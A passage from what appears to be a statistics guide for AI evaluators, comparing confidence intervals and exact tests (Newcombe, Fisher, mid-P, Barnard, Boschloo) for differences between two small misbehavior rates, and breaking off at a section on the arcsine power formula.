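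Requiring the two Wilson intervals not to overlap is much stricter than requiring Newcombe's interval to exclude zero. If A and B each get 1,000 trials and B misbehaves in 10, Newcombe's interval first excludes zero when A misbehaves in 22. The Wilson intervals don't separate until A misbehaves in 27, although the pooled z-test already gives a p-value of 0.007 at 26 (calculation).

### The rivals

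Agresti and Caffo proposed a simpler fix. It adds one misbehavior and one trial without misbehavior to each group before calculating the ordinary Wald interval. In the running example, the counts become 21 of 1,002 and 11 of 1,002. Neither group's standard error can then be zero.

The Miettinen–Nurminen interval applies Wilson's idea directly to the difference. For each candidate difference $\Delta$, a computer finds the pair of rates $\tilde p_A$ and $\tilde p_B$ that fits the data best among all pairs that differ by exactly $\Delta$. It then calculates

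$$T(\Delta) = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B - \Delta}{\sqrt{\left(\dfrac{\tilde p_A(1-\tilde p_A)}{n_A} + \dfrac{\tilde p_B(1-\tilde p_B)}{n_B}\right)\dfrac{N}{N-1}}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials. The interval contains every $\Delta$ for which $T$ is between −1.96 and 1.96. At $\Delta = 0$, this is the N−1 chi-squared test, so the test and the interval always agree about whether the difference is significant. An older version by Mee leaves out the factor $N/(N-1)$ and agrees with Pearson's test instead, as the guide *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* explains.

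Exact unconditional intervals guarantee coverage of at least 95%. Many pairs of true rates share the same difference (2% and 1%, or 51% and 50%), and a result may be surprising under one pair but not another. These methods calculate exact binomial probabilities for every such pair and exclude a difference from the interval only if the data are surprising under all of them. The methods differ in how they rank results by how extreme they are, and the choice of ranking can matter more than the guarantee.

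Fagerland and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest. Survival at 24 hours was 7 of 34 on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on the high dose, a difference of 18 percentage points. The exact Santner–Snell interval runs from −6.9 to 41 points, while the exact Agresti–Min interval runs from 2.4 to 35, close to Newcombe's 1.9 to 34.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for each true rate, which describes what the evaluator believes before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $X$ misbehaviors in $n$ trials, it updates to a beta distribution with parameters $1+X$ and $1+n-X$. A computer can draw thousands of rates from A's distribution and from B's, subtract them in pairs and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

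The same draws give the probability that B is better, which a p-value can't. In the running example it is about 97% (calculation). That figure depends on the prior, which here assumes before testing that there is only a 2% chance that the misbehavior rate is below 2%, an assumption few evaluators of a modern chatbot would believe.

The table compares the methods on three examples, in percentage points (calculation):

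| Method | 20 of 1,000 against 10 of 1,000 | 4 of 100 against 0 of 100 | 100 of 10,000 against 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.06 to 2.06 | 0.2 to 7.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Newcombe | −0.09 to 2.16 | −0.4 to 9.8 | −0.9 to 1.2 |
| Agresti–Caffo | −0.10 to 2.09 | −0.7 to 8.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen | −0.07 to 2.18 | 0.2 to 9.9 | −0.9 to 1.2 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.08 to 2.13 | −0.2 to 9.1 | −0.8 to 1.1 |

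The choice of interval hardly matters in the running example. With four misbehaviors against none, however, Newcombe's interval contains zero while the Miettinen–Nurminen interval just excludes it, consistent with the N−1 test's p-value of 0.044. An evaluator who reports a pooled z-test next to a Newcombe interval may therefore have to explain why they disagree, even in larger samples. With 21 misbehaviors against 10 in 1,000 trials each, for example, the pooled test gives a p-value of 0.046, but Newcombe's lower limit is −0.001 points.

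Five misbehaviors in one group and none in the other are enough for Newcombe's interval to exclude zero. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), which reports Newcombe intervals for the effect of wording on models' choices, seems to include a case like this. One of GPT-4.1's gaps is 4.2 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 9.4, which matches 5 of 120 runs against 0 of 120 (calculation). The interval extends 5.2 points above the estimate and 3.9 below it, whereas a Wald interval would extend equally in both directions.

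When A misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 trials and B in 0 of 200, the Agresti–Caffo interval differs from the others. The one misbehavior it adds to each group barely changes A's rate but raises B's from 0% to 0.5%, so the interval's center drops from 1 point to 0.5. Its upper limit of 1.5 points is also implausible, because the difference can't exceed A's rate, which is unlikely to be above 1.21%. The uniform prior shifts the estimate in the same way, but the beta distributions give no probability to rates below zero.

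### What the comparisons found

Newcombe introduced the interval in a comparison of 11 methods. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference between proportions* (Peer and Azriel, 2023) reports that Newcombe judged the methods by average coverage, minimum coverage and how often they missed, and that the new interval did well on all three. According to Krishnamoorthy and Zhang, Newcombe found it comparable to methods that take much more computation, including Miettinen and Nurminen's.

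Agresti and Caffo tested several of these intervals with small groups. They calculated coverage for pairs of true rates spread evenly over all possible values from 0 to 1, then averaged the results. They also counted the share of pairs for which the coverage of a 95% interval was below 93%:

| Trials in each group | Wald | Agresti–Caffo | Newcombe | Approximate Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10: average coverage | 89.1% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
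| 10 and 10: share below 93% | 88.0% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 30 and 30: average coverage | 93.3% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 30 and 30: share below 93% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 30 and 10: average coverage | 89.5% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| 30 and 10: share below 93% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The approximate Bayesian interval uses a uniform prior and a normal approximation. All three alternatives perform far better than the Wald interval. Agresti and Caffo's method rarely has poor coverage but is conservative on average. Newcombe's average coverage is closer to 95%, but its coverage can fall lower. In 10,000 random settings with 10 to 30 trials per group, its lowest coverage was 86%, against 92% for Agresti and Caffo's. Newcombe's poor coverage occurred mainly when the true rates were nearly 100 percentage points apart, which is unlikely when comparing two versions of a model.

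Averages over all possible rates are a poor guide to how an interval performs at misbehavior rates of 1% or 2%. If both rates are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, both fall below 2% only 0.04% of the time. Agresti and Caffo looked separately at the case where both rates are close to zero. They found that both their interval and Newcombe's are conservative there, with their own more conservative, and they slightly prefer Newcombe's or the Bayesian interval in that case.

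Fagerland and colleagues reached similar conclusions from exact calculations. With small groups, none of the approximate intervals does particularly well when both rates are near zero. The Agresti–Caffo interval becomes acceptable with 30 or more trials in each group, and Newcombe's with 40 or more. For groups of more than 30 trials, they recommend Newcombe's because it performs slightly better when rates are near zero. For smaller groups, they prefer the exact Agresti–Min interval.

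Later comparisons also tested few small rates. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang found Newcombe's and Miettinen and Nurminen's intervals about equally good, but they too drew rates evenly from 0 to 1. *Confidence Intervals for Two Proportions* (2025) found that score intervals kept their coverage closest to 95% with groups of 20 and 30, but it considered no case with fewer than five events among the 50 observations, an overall rate of 10%.

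We calculated that if both true rates are 1% and each version gets 100 trials, Newcombe's interval contains the true difference of zero about 99.7% of the time. Nearly all the misses occur when one version misbehaves at least five times and the other never does. An interval with "acceptable" coverage near zero can therefore be very conservative. Experiments like this would rarely show a false difference, but they would also rarely detect a real one.

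### A dispute about what coverage should mean

In 2007, Santner and colleagues compared small-sample intervals and advised against the score interval for a difference. According to Fagerland and colleagues, its coverage was below the nominal 90% in nearly half of the cases studied. Santner and colleagues recommended exact intervals instead, ranking Coe and Tamhane's first and Agresti and Min's second.

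In their reply, *In defence of score intervals for proportions and their differences*, Newcombe and Nurminen (2011) argued that the poor results came from Mee's version of the interval, which they consider inferior to Miettinen and Nurminen's. More fundamentally, they argued that an interval's average coverage, rather than its minimum, should match the stated confidence level.

The choice of criterion explains most of the disagreement. Coverage jumps up and down as the true rates change, so an interval that averages 90% coverage will have less than 90% at many rates, and Santner and colleagues would count each of these as a failure. An interval whose coverage never drops below 90% must have more than 90% at nearly all rates, so it is wider than it needs to be in most experiments.

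The difference between the two versions of the score interval matters less to an AI evaluator. The factor $N/(N-1)$ widens the standard error by 2.6% with 10 trials per group, but by only 0.025% with 1,000 (calculation). An evaluator who wants the best estimate of how much a rate changed can reasonably follow Newcombe and Nurminen. A developer who has promised regulators that an interval will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rates, needs an exact method.

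Intervals with that guarantee take a lot of computation. Peer and Azriel searched for the shortest possible exact intervals and found near-optimal ones only for groups smaller than 15. Their total lengths were 1.5% to 5% shorter than the best competitor's. According to the R guide, the one R package found to offer an exact interval for the difference can take prohibitively long to run.

### Evidence from language model evaluations

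Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for language model benchmarks. For a single model, they drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both did well. For comparisons between two models, they recommend the Bayesian interval when data are scarce, but they don't report how it compares with Newcombe's interval.

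In their appendix, they check what happens when true rates don't follow the uniform prior. They try success rates that cluster around 17%, 50% or 83%, and fixed success rates as high as 95%. That highest fixed rate means a 5% failure rate, which is still well above the 1% to 2% that concerns us. With skewed rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this improved quickly as the number of questions grew.

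When the true rate is 1%, the Wald interval from 100 trials contains it in only 63% of experiments, mostly because 37% of experiments show no misbehavior. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior Bayesian interval both contain it in 92.1%, since each misses whenever there are three or more misbehaviors. With 1,000 trials, both reach 96.4% (calculation). The case against the Wald interval is even stronger at low rates than in the published simulations, while the two recommended alternatives perform almost identically.

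One of Bowyer and colleagues' reasons for preferring Bayesian intervals is weak, namely that Newcombe's interval is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. The Python library statsmodels uses Newcombe's interval by default for the difference between two independent proportions, under the name "newcomb", and already did in release 0.12.2. Several R packages offer it too, and so does the FREQ procedure in the commercial package SAS, according to *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS*.

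The option "score" produces Newcombe's interval in the R package DescTools but Miettinen and Nurminen's in SAS. A mix-up could easily go unnoticed because the two intervals can be very close. In the R guide's example, which compares 36 events among 154 people with 12 among 77, Newcombe's interval is −3.6 to 17.5 percentage points and Miettinen and Nurminen's is −3.6 to 17.7.

AI researchers have started to use these methods. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures how much text language models have memorized. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for single rates, Newcombe's interval when it subtracts a rate estimated from a separate control group, and Newcombe's paired version when two models score the same texts.

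Other tools still handle single rates better than differences. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for one model but uses the bootstrap for the difference between two models on the same items. The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that it performs poorly with small samples. Like the Wald interval, the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point when neither model misbehaves, because every resample then also shows no misbehavior.

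## What does Fisher's exact test guarantee, and what does it cost?

The pooled z-test and Newcombe's interval rely on approximations, so neither guarantees its stated error rate. An evaluator who has promised to keep false alarms at or below 5%, whatever the true rates are, needs a test built on exact probabilities. The best known is Fisher's exact test. It guarantees the 5% limit, but it misses more real differences than necessary, especially when misbehavior is rare.

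### Deriving the test

Suppose versions A and B have the same true rate $p$. The probability that A misbehaves $k$ times in $n_A$ trials while B misbehaves $t-k$ times in $n_B$ trials is the product of two binomial probabilities:

$$\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{n_B}{t-k}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{n_A+n_B-t}.$$

We can't calculate this without knowing $p$. Fisher's solution was to consider only experiments with the same total number of misbehaviors, $t$, as the one that actually happened. If both versions have the same rate, the total is itself a binomial count from $n_A+n_B$ trials, with probability

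$$\binom{n_A+n_B}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{n_A+n_B-t}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of each split for a fixed total, and everything involving $p$ cancels:

$$P(X_A = k \mid t) = \frac{\binom{n_A}{k}\binom{n_B}{t-k}}{\binom{n_A+n_B}{t}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. In the running example, it gives the probability of each possible number of misbehaviors in A's 1,000 trials if 30 misbehaviors were scattered at random among all 2,000 trials.

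The one-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in the same direction. For 20 misbehaviors against 10, we add the probabilities that A gets 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 30:

$$0.0275 + 0.0129 + 0.0052 + 0.0025 = 0.048,$$

where the last term covers 23 or more. With equal numbers of trials, the distribution is symmetric, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.096 (calculation). The pooled z-test gave 0.066 for the same data.

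When misbehavior is rare and both versions have the same number of trials, Fisher's test is almost the same as a test of whether a coin is fair. If the two versions misbehave at the same underlying rate, each misbehavior is about equally likely to have come from A or from B. In 30 flips of a fair coin, a split of 20 to 10 or worse has a probability of 0.099, close to the exact Fisher p-value of 0.096. The number of trials hardly matters, and 20 misbehaviors against 10 would give a p-value of about 0.099 even with a million trials of each version.

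Two common definitions of the two-sided p-value can give different results when the groups have unequal numbers of trials, even if the sizes are close. One doubles the one-sided value. The other, known as the Fisher–Irwin version, adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one. In Lydersen's table of 27 observations, with groups of 13 and 14, the one-sided p-value is 0.041, doubling gives 0.082, and the Fisher–Irwin version gives 0.057. An evaluator who reports Fisher's test on unequal groups should therefore say which version they used.

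### What the test guarantees

If the two true rates are equal, Fisher's test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever that shared rate is and however many trials are run. Lydersen, Laake and Fagerland (2007) prove this in two steps in their slides *Bedre hypotesetester i 2x2 tabeller* ("Better hypothesis tests in 2×2 tables"). First, for any fixed total of misbehaviors across the two groups, the splits that the test rejects have a combined probability of at most 5%. Second, the overall false-alarm rate is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each total occurs, so it can't exceed 5% either.

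The word "exact" refers to this upper limit, and the actual error rate can be far lower. Fay and Hunsberger (2017) point out in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* that it is easy to misread "exact" as meaning that the error rate equals the stated level.

The proof relies on the binomial model, but Fisher's test also has a justification that doesn't depend on how evaluators chose the prompts. Suppose evaluators send a random half of a fixed set of 2,000 prompts to version A and the rest to version B. If every prompt would have produced the same result with either version, the random assignment alone produces the hypergeometric distribution that the test uses.

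That null hypothesis is stricter than most evaluators want, because a new version may well fix some prompts and break others while its overall rate stays the same. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that, when the two halves are equal in size, the test still gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time as long as the two versions would misbehave on the same number of prompts in the set. For unequal groups, they show that doubling the one-sided p-value preserves this guarantee for a one-sided test, and that a two-sided test needs a factor of four.

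### Why so few false alarms are a problem

When the total number of events is fixed, they can be split between the two groups in only a few ways, so only a few p-values are possible. Agresti (2001) gives an example in *Exact inference for categorical data*. With four observations in each group and four events in total, the one-sided p-value can only be 0.014, 0.243, 0.757, 0.986 or 1. A test at the 5% level rejects only when the p-value is 0.014, so its false-alarm rate is 1.4%, well below the 5% allowed.

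Rare misbehavior creates the same problem in experiments with hundreds or thousands of trials, because the number of possible splits depends on the number of misbehaviors. If all $t$ misbehaviors come from one version, the two-sided p-value is about $2 \times (1/2)^t$. That is 0.125 for four misbehaviors, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With equal numbers of trials, then, 5 against 0 is not significant at the 5% level and 6 against 0 is. (The exact p-value for 5 against 0 is slightly below 0.0625, but it stays above 0.05 as long as each version has at least 25 trials.)

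Fisher's test can't give a significant result when an experiment yields five or fewer misbehaviors in total, however they are split between the two versions. With 100 trials of each version and a true rate of 2% in both, 79% of experiments yield five or fewer. In this setup, the nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% (calculation).

The table compares false-alarm rates at the 5% level with those of the pooled z-test and of mid-P, a modification of Fisher's test (calculation):

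| Trials of each version | True rate of both versions | Fisher's exact test | Mid-P | Pooled z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

A test with a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% also rejects less often when the rates differ. With 1,000 trials of each version and true rates of 2% and 1%, Fisher's test detects the difference about 38% of the time, against about 45% for the pooled z-test (calculation, using a normal approximation with Yates's correction for Fisher's test).

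In theory, one can use the remaining 3.6% by tossing a biased coin. In Agresti's example, the test would reject on the second most extreme split with probability 0.16, raising the false-alarm rate to exactly 5%. This randomized test has excellent theoretical properties, but researchers don't want a conclusion about a model to depend on a coin toss. Fay and Hunsberger calculate that if two researchers used it to compare 1 of 6 with 7 of 9, they would reach different decisions 42% of the time.

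### Mid-P

Mid-P is a simpler remedy. It counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. In the running example, the probability of exactly 20 misbehaviors for A is 0.0275, so the one-sided mid-P is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.0275 + 0.0129 + 0.0052 + 0.0025 \approx 0.034,$$

and the two-sided value is about 0.069 (calculation), close to the pooled z-test's 0.066.

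*False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) attributes the method to H. O. Lancaster (1961) and describes it as averaging the ordinary p-value with the next smaller possible one. Here the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.096, for 20 against 10. The next smaller is 0.041, for 21 against 9, and the average is 0.069.

When the null hypothesis is true, an ideal p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages one half. Ordinary p-values from discrete data are too large on average, because each one includes the full probability of the observed result. Mid-P averages exactly one half, and its distribution is closer to the ideal one.

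In return, the evaluator gives up the guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level, although the rate can never exceed twice that level. This is because mid-P is never less than half the ordinary p-value, so a mid-P of 0.05 or less means that the ordinary p-value is at most 0.10. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) uses this bound when combining results from several tests. In practice, the false-alarm rate is rarely close to the bound. Fay and Hunsberger describe a 1991 study by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff that covered 3,125 combinations of sample sizes and true rates. Mid-P tests at the 5% level typically kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of those combinations.

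For rare misbehavior, mid-P usually agrees with the pooled z-test. The next table shows how many times version A must misbehave, for a given count from version B, before each test finds a significant difference at the 5% level with 1,000 trials of each (calculation):

| Misbehaviors by B | Pooled z-test | Mid-P | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
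| 5 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 21 | 21 | 22 |

In every row, Fisher's test requires one more misbehavior for significance than mid-P does. The pooled z-test and mid-P differ only when B never misbehaves, where 4 against 0 is significant under the z-test. With equal rates and equal numbers of trials, four misbehaviors would all come from A or all from B about one time in eight, so mid-P seems more sensible here.

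### Barnard's test

George Barnard proposed a different exact test in 1945. It keeps the guarantee without fixing the total number of misbehaviors, so statisticians call it unconditional.

Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003) work through an example in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*. In a vaccine trial, 7 of 15 vaccinated people caught influenza, against 12 of 15 who received a placebo. The test has four steps:

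1. Choose a statistic that measures how far apart the two groups are. They use the pooled $z$, which is 1.894 for these data.
2. List every possible result, from 0 to 15 infections in each group, and mark those with a $z$ of at least 1.894. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible results, whereas Fisher's test considers only the 12 with 19 infections in total.
3. Pick a candidate for the common infection rate and add up the binomial probabilities of the marked results.
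4. Repeat this for every rate between 0 and 1. The largest sum is the p-value.

The largest sum is 0.0341, at an infection rate of 33.65%. Using this worst case as the p-value makes it valid whatever the true common rate is. Fisher's one-sided p-value for the same data is 0.0641.

Barnard's p-value is smaller because 256 results produce many more distinct values of the statistic than 12 do, so the test can get closer to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Taking the worst case over all common rates raises the p-value, but Mehta and Senchaudhuri report that in tables with two rows and two columns, the extra values lower it by more. In bigger tables, Fisher's approach can have more power.

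Software often uses the name "Barnard's test" for any procedure of this kind, but Barnard's own 1947 version, called CSM, ranks results in a more elaborate way. It starts with the most extreme result and repeatedly adds whichever neighboring one keeps the worst-case probability lowest. Fay and Hunsberger cite a comparison in which CSM had the highest average power of the unconditional tests studied, but it can be very slow to compute.

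### Boschloo's test

In 1970, R. D. Boschloo combined the two ideas in a test that follows the same steps as Barnard's but uses Fisher's p-value as the statistic. The test marks every possible result whose Fisher p-value is no larger than the observed one, then finds the common rate at which the marked results have the highest total probability.

Boschloo's p-value is never larger than Fisher's. Suppose Fisher's p-value is 0.06. Fisher's guarantee is that p-values of 0.06 or less occur at most 6% of the time when the two true rates are equal, whatever rate the two groups share. Boschloo's p-value is the highest such probability across all shared rates, so it can't exceed 0.06. Boschloo's test therefore rejects whenever Fisher's does, and sometimes when Fisher's doesn't, with the same guarantee. An evaluator who wants only the guarantee on false alarms has no statistical reason to prefer Fisher's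 test, although it is much faster to compute.

The worst case may occur at a common rate that the data rule out. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos suggested searching only the rates inside a very wide confidence interval, such as 99.99%, and adding the small probability that the interval misses the true rate to the p-value, which keeps the guarantee. In one of Lydersen's examples, this changes an unconditional p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499. Because this choice can move a result across the significance threshold, evaluators need to make it in advance too.

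The free R package exact2x2, which Fay (2025) documents in *Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for 2x2 Tables*, offers Fisher's test, Boschloo's test and mid-P versions of both. The mid-P version of Boschloo's test lacks the guarantee, so it is not an exact test.

### How much do the alternatives gain?

Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009) conclude that Fisher's traditional test "should practically never be used". They recommend an unconditional test or mid-P instead.

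Their main example is the epinephrine trial from the discussion of intervals, in which 7 of 34 children survived in one group and 1 of 34 in the other. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.054, compared with 0.028 from an unconditional exact test and 0.030 from mid-P. The investigators used Fisher's test, so their result narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level. Fisher's test compares the result with only the eight other ways of dividing eight survivors between the groups, while the unconditional test considers all 1,225 possible outcomes.

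According to the 2007 slides, if the true rates are 3% and 20%, Fisher's test needs 60 observations per group for 80% power, while the mid-P test and Boschloo's test each need 52. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) reports power of 64% for Fisher's test and 76% to 81% for three unconditional tests when the true rates are 1% and 15% and each group has 50 observations.

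These differences are much larger than a fall from 2% to 1%, and the experiments are much smaller than most AI evaluations. The gap narrows as the number of misbehaviors grows. For 20 misbehaviors against 10, the p-value is 0.096 with Fisher's test and 0.069 with mid-P, and neither is significant at the 5% level. But an evaluation with 10,000 trials and three misbehaviors is still a small sample for this purpose.

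Fisher's test can lose power when the sample size increases. With true rates of 1% and 80% and a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, Fay and Hunsberger calculate that its power is 71.7% with five observations per group and 63.2% with six. The extra observations change which splits, and therefore which p-values, are possible. With six per group, the largest p-value that meets the threshold happens to be further below it.

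### Should the test fix the total?

Frank Yates, who had worked on the problem with Fisher in the 1930s, thought it was a mistake to criticize Fisher's test for wasting part of its permitted false-alarm rate. He argued in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (1984) that the total number of events in the two groups reflects how informative an experiment was but is almost no evidence of which group has the higher rate, so we should judge a result only against others that were equally informative.

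Yates illustrated the argument with a card game. Two players deal five cards face down from each of two packs and bet on whether the first hand contains at least three more red cards than the second. If the draws are treated as coin flips, the probability is 5.5%. But suppose one player learns how many of the ten cards are red. If five are red, the probability rises to 10.3%. If four or six are red, it falls to 2.4%, and if two or fewer are red, the bet can't win. A player who ignores the total and offers odds based on 5.5% will lose money to one who uses it.

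The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of four misbehaviors against none, where the pooled z-test gives a p-value of 0.043 and Fisher's test gives 0.12. Most experiments at such low rates produce too few misbehaviors for a significant result, which keeps the z-test's long-run false-alarm rate low. But once we know there were four misbehaviors, those experiments seem irrelevant.

Barnard came to accept this view and abandoned the unconditional test within a few years of proposing it. In the published discussion of Yates's paper, he examined a table with three successes out of three in one group and none out of three in the other. For one representative alternative to equal rates, the split of successes between the groups contained almost 14 times as much information about the difference as the total number of successes did.

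The main objection to Fisher's test is that it treats the total number of misbehaviors as fixed. In a real experiment, evaluators fix only the number of trials, and the total would vary if they repeated the experiment. A guarantee about how often a test goes wrong over many repetitions should therefore account for all the totals that could occur, and by that standard Fisher's test is needlessly conservative.

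Joseph Berkson made this case in 1978 with tables of false-alarm rates similar to the one above. For a one-sided 5% test with 100 observations per group and a true rate of 20% in both groups, the false-alarm rate was 3.5% for Fisher's test and 5.0% for the uncorrected normal test. Berkson also described a hypothetical drug trial in which 30 of 35 patients recovered on a new treatment and 24 of 35 on the old one. Fisher's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.077 and the normal test gave 0.044, and Berkson thought that using Fisher's test would lose a useful finding. Yates replied that 0.077, or about 1 in 13, is already worthwhile evidence for the new treatment, and that no scientist should base a decision on one trial of that size.

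Much of the disagreement is about thresholds. Yates wanted statisticians to report the p-value they obtained and stop treating 5% as a dividing line. Without a threshold, there is no permitted false-alarm rate for Fisher's test to fall short of. Agresti suspects the dispute would be less heated if the two approaches gave more similar answers when only a few results are possible.

AI evaluators often apply thresholds, for example when they flag every category in which a new model is significantly worse. Across dozens of categories and releases, they have good reason to care about long-run error rates, which favors mid-P or an unconditional test. I find Yates's argument persuasive for describing how surprising one particular split is. It supports both mid-P and Fisher's ordinary p-value, since both treat the total as fixed.

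Whichever side is right, it would help to adopt a suggestion Yates made when discussing quality control, which was to label an experiment "No verdict" when the total number of misbehaviors is too small for any split to be significant. Under Fisher's test with equal numbers of trials, this applies to totals of five or fewer. Reporting "no significant difference" after two misbehaviors against one makes the models sound similar, when the experiment could not have shown that they differed.

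### No method has every desirable property

Fay and Hunsberger reviewed the exact methods and concluded that none has all the properties statisticians want. They wanted a guaranteed limit on false alarms, good power, a p-value and confidence interval that agree, power that increases with more data, and reasonably fast calculations.

The Fisher–Irwin test can reject equal rates even when the confidence interval based on it includes "no difference". For 7 of 262 against 30 of 494, the p-value for equal rates is 0.04996, which is just significant at the 5% level. But the same method does not reject an odds ratio of 0.99 or 1.01. (The odds ratio is one group's odds of an event divided by the other's, and equals 1 when the rates are equal.) The set of odds ratios that the test does not reject therefore has a gap around 1. An ordinary confidence interval has no gaps, so it includes 1.

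Unconditional tests can also give odd results. Comparing 5 successes in 9 trials with 7 in 7, one such test gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding one more trial to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05 either way, to 0.051 if the trial is a success and 0.172 if it is a failure.

Fay and Hunsberger suggest the one-sided form of Fisher's test when speed matters, along with a "melded" confidence interval, which Fay helped develop and which agrees with that test. An unconditional test has more power but takes more computing. If a strict guarantee isn't vital, they consider mid-P a good approximation to the more powerful unconditional tests. They also advise doubling the one-sided p-value, because people who find a difference nearly always then say which group is worse.

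That last piece of advice matters only when the numbers of trials differ. It matches the view of Yates, who quoted a 1946 letter in which Fisher defended doubling. Following it also avoids the hole in the previous example.

### Five misbehaviors against none

Suppose version A misbehaves in 5 of 1,000 trials and version B in none. These are the results (calculation):

| Method | Two-sided p-value or 95% interval | Significant at 5%? |
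|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.062 | No |
| Boschloo's test, all common rates | about 0.06 | No |
| Boschloo's test, plausible common rates only | about 0.04 | Yes |
| Mid-P | 0.031 | Yes |
| Barnard's test with the pooled $z$ | about 0.03 | Yes |
| Pooled z-test | 0.025 | Yes |
| Newcombe interval | 0.02 to 1.17 points | Yes |

Boschloo's test barely improves on Fisher's here if it searches every misbehavior rate the two groups could share. The worst case comes from rates such as 50%, at which 2,000 trials would produce about 1,000 misbehaviors and Fisher's test would have a false-alarm rate close to the permitted maximum. Five misbehaviors in 2,000 trials rule out any such rate. Berger and Boos's method, with a 99.9999% interval, restricts the search to rates below about 1.3%, which lowers the p-value to about 0.04. This restriction makes Boschloo's test much more useful for rare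 misbehavior.

These methods are all correct, but they measure slightly different things, and with these data their results fall on opposite sides of 0.05. The evidence is the same in every row. If the versions were equally likely to misbehave, all five misbehaviors would come from the same version about one time in 16.

An evaluator who picks the method after seeing this table can report whichever conclusion is more convenient. If the old version misbehaved five times and the new one never did, a developer who wants to show progress could use the pooled z-test and announce a significant improvement. If the counts were reversed, the same developer could use Fisher's test and report no significant change. Each choice would look reasonable on its own, but together they would make improvements easier to find than regressions.

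Evaluators should therefore write down the test before running any trials, including whether it is one-sided, how it defines a two-sided p-value, and any restriction on the common rate. If they use Fisher's test, they should report a melded interval with it, because in this example the Newcombe interval excludes zero even though Fisher's test does not reject equal rates.

The report should give the raw counts, so that readers can apply another method, and the exact p-value, not just "significant" or "not significant". For example, the evaluator could write, "Version A misbehaved in 5 of 1,000 trials and version B in 0 of 1,000 (two-sided Fisher's exact test, chosen in advance: p = 0.062)." The evaluator can add that mid-P gives 0.031, as long as the planned test still determines the official conclusion.

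## How does the arcsine power formula work, and can it be trusted for small rates?

The number of trials evaluators need depends on the rates themselves as well as the size of the change they hope to detect. With 1,000 trials of each version, they would detect a fall from 2% to 1% about 45% of the time, but a fall from 51% to 50% only about 7% of the time (calculation). This is because the variance of an observed rate, $p(1-p)/n$, is about 17 times as large near 50% as near 1.5%.

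Cohen (1988) gives a similar example in *Differences between Proportions*, a chapter of a handbook on statistical power. With 46 observations in each group, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 48% power when the true rates are 65% and 45%, but 82% power when they are 25% and 5%, even though both pairs differ by 20 points. Cohen solved this by measuring the difference on a new scale, on which equal distances are about equally easy to detect.

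### Stabilizing the variance

We want a function $g$ such that $g(\hat p)$ has the same variance whatever the true rate is. The delta method shows how to find one. Over a short range, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so $g$ multiplies small random errors by its slope at the true rate, $g'(p)$. The standard deviation of $g(\hat p)$ is therefore about

$$g'(p)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true rate drops out if the slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Integrating that slope gives

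$$g(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

with the angle in radians. The variance of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\hat p}$ is then about $1/n$ at any true rate. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where observed rates vary little, and compresses it in the middle, where they vary a lot.

Cohen's $h$ is the difference between two transformed rates:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}.$$

For true rates of 2% and 1%, it is 0.2838 − 0.2003 = 0.0835 (calculation).

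### From h to a number of trials

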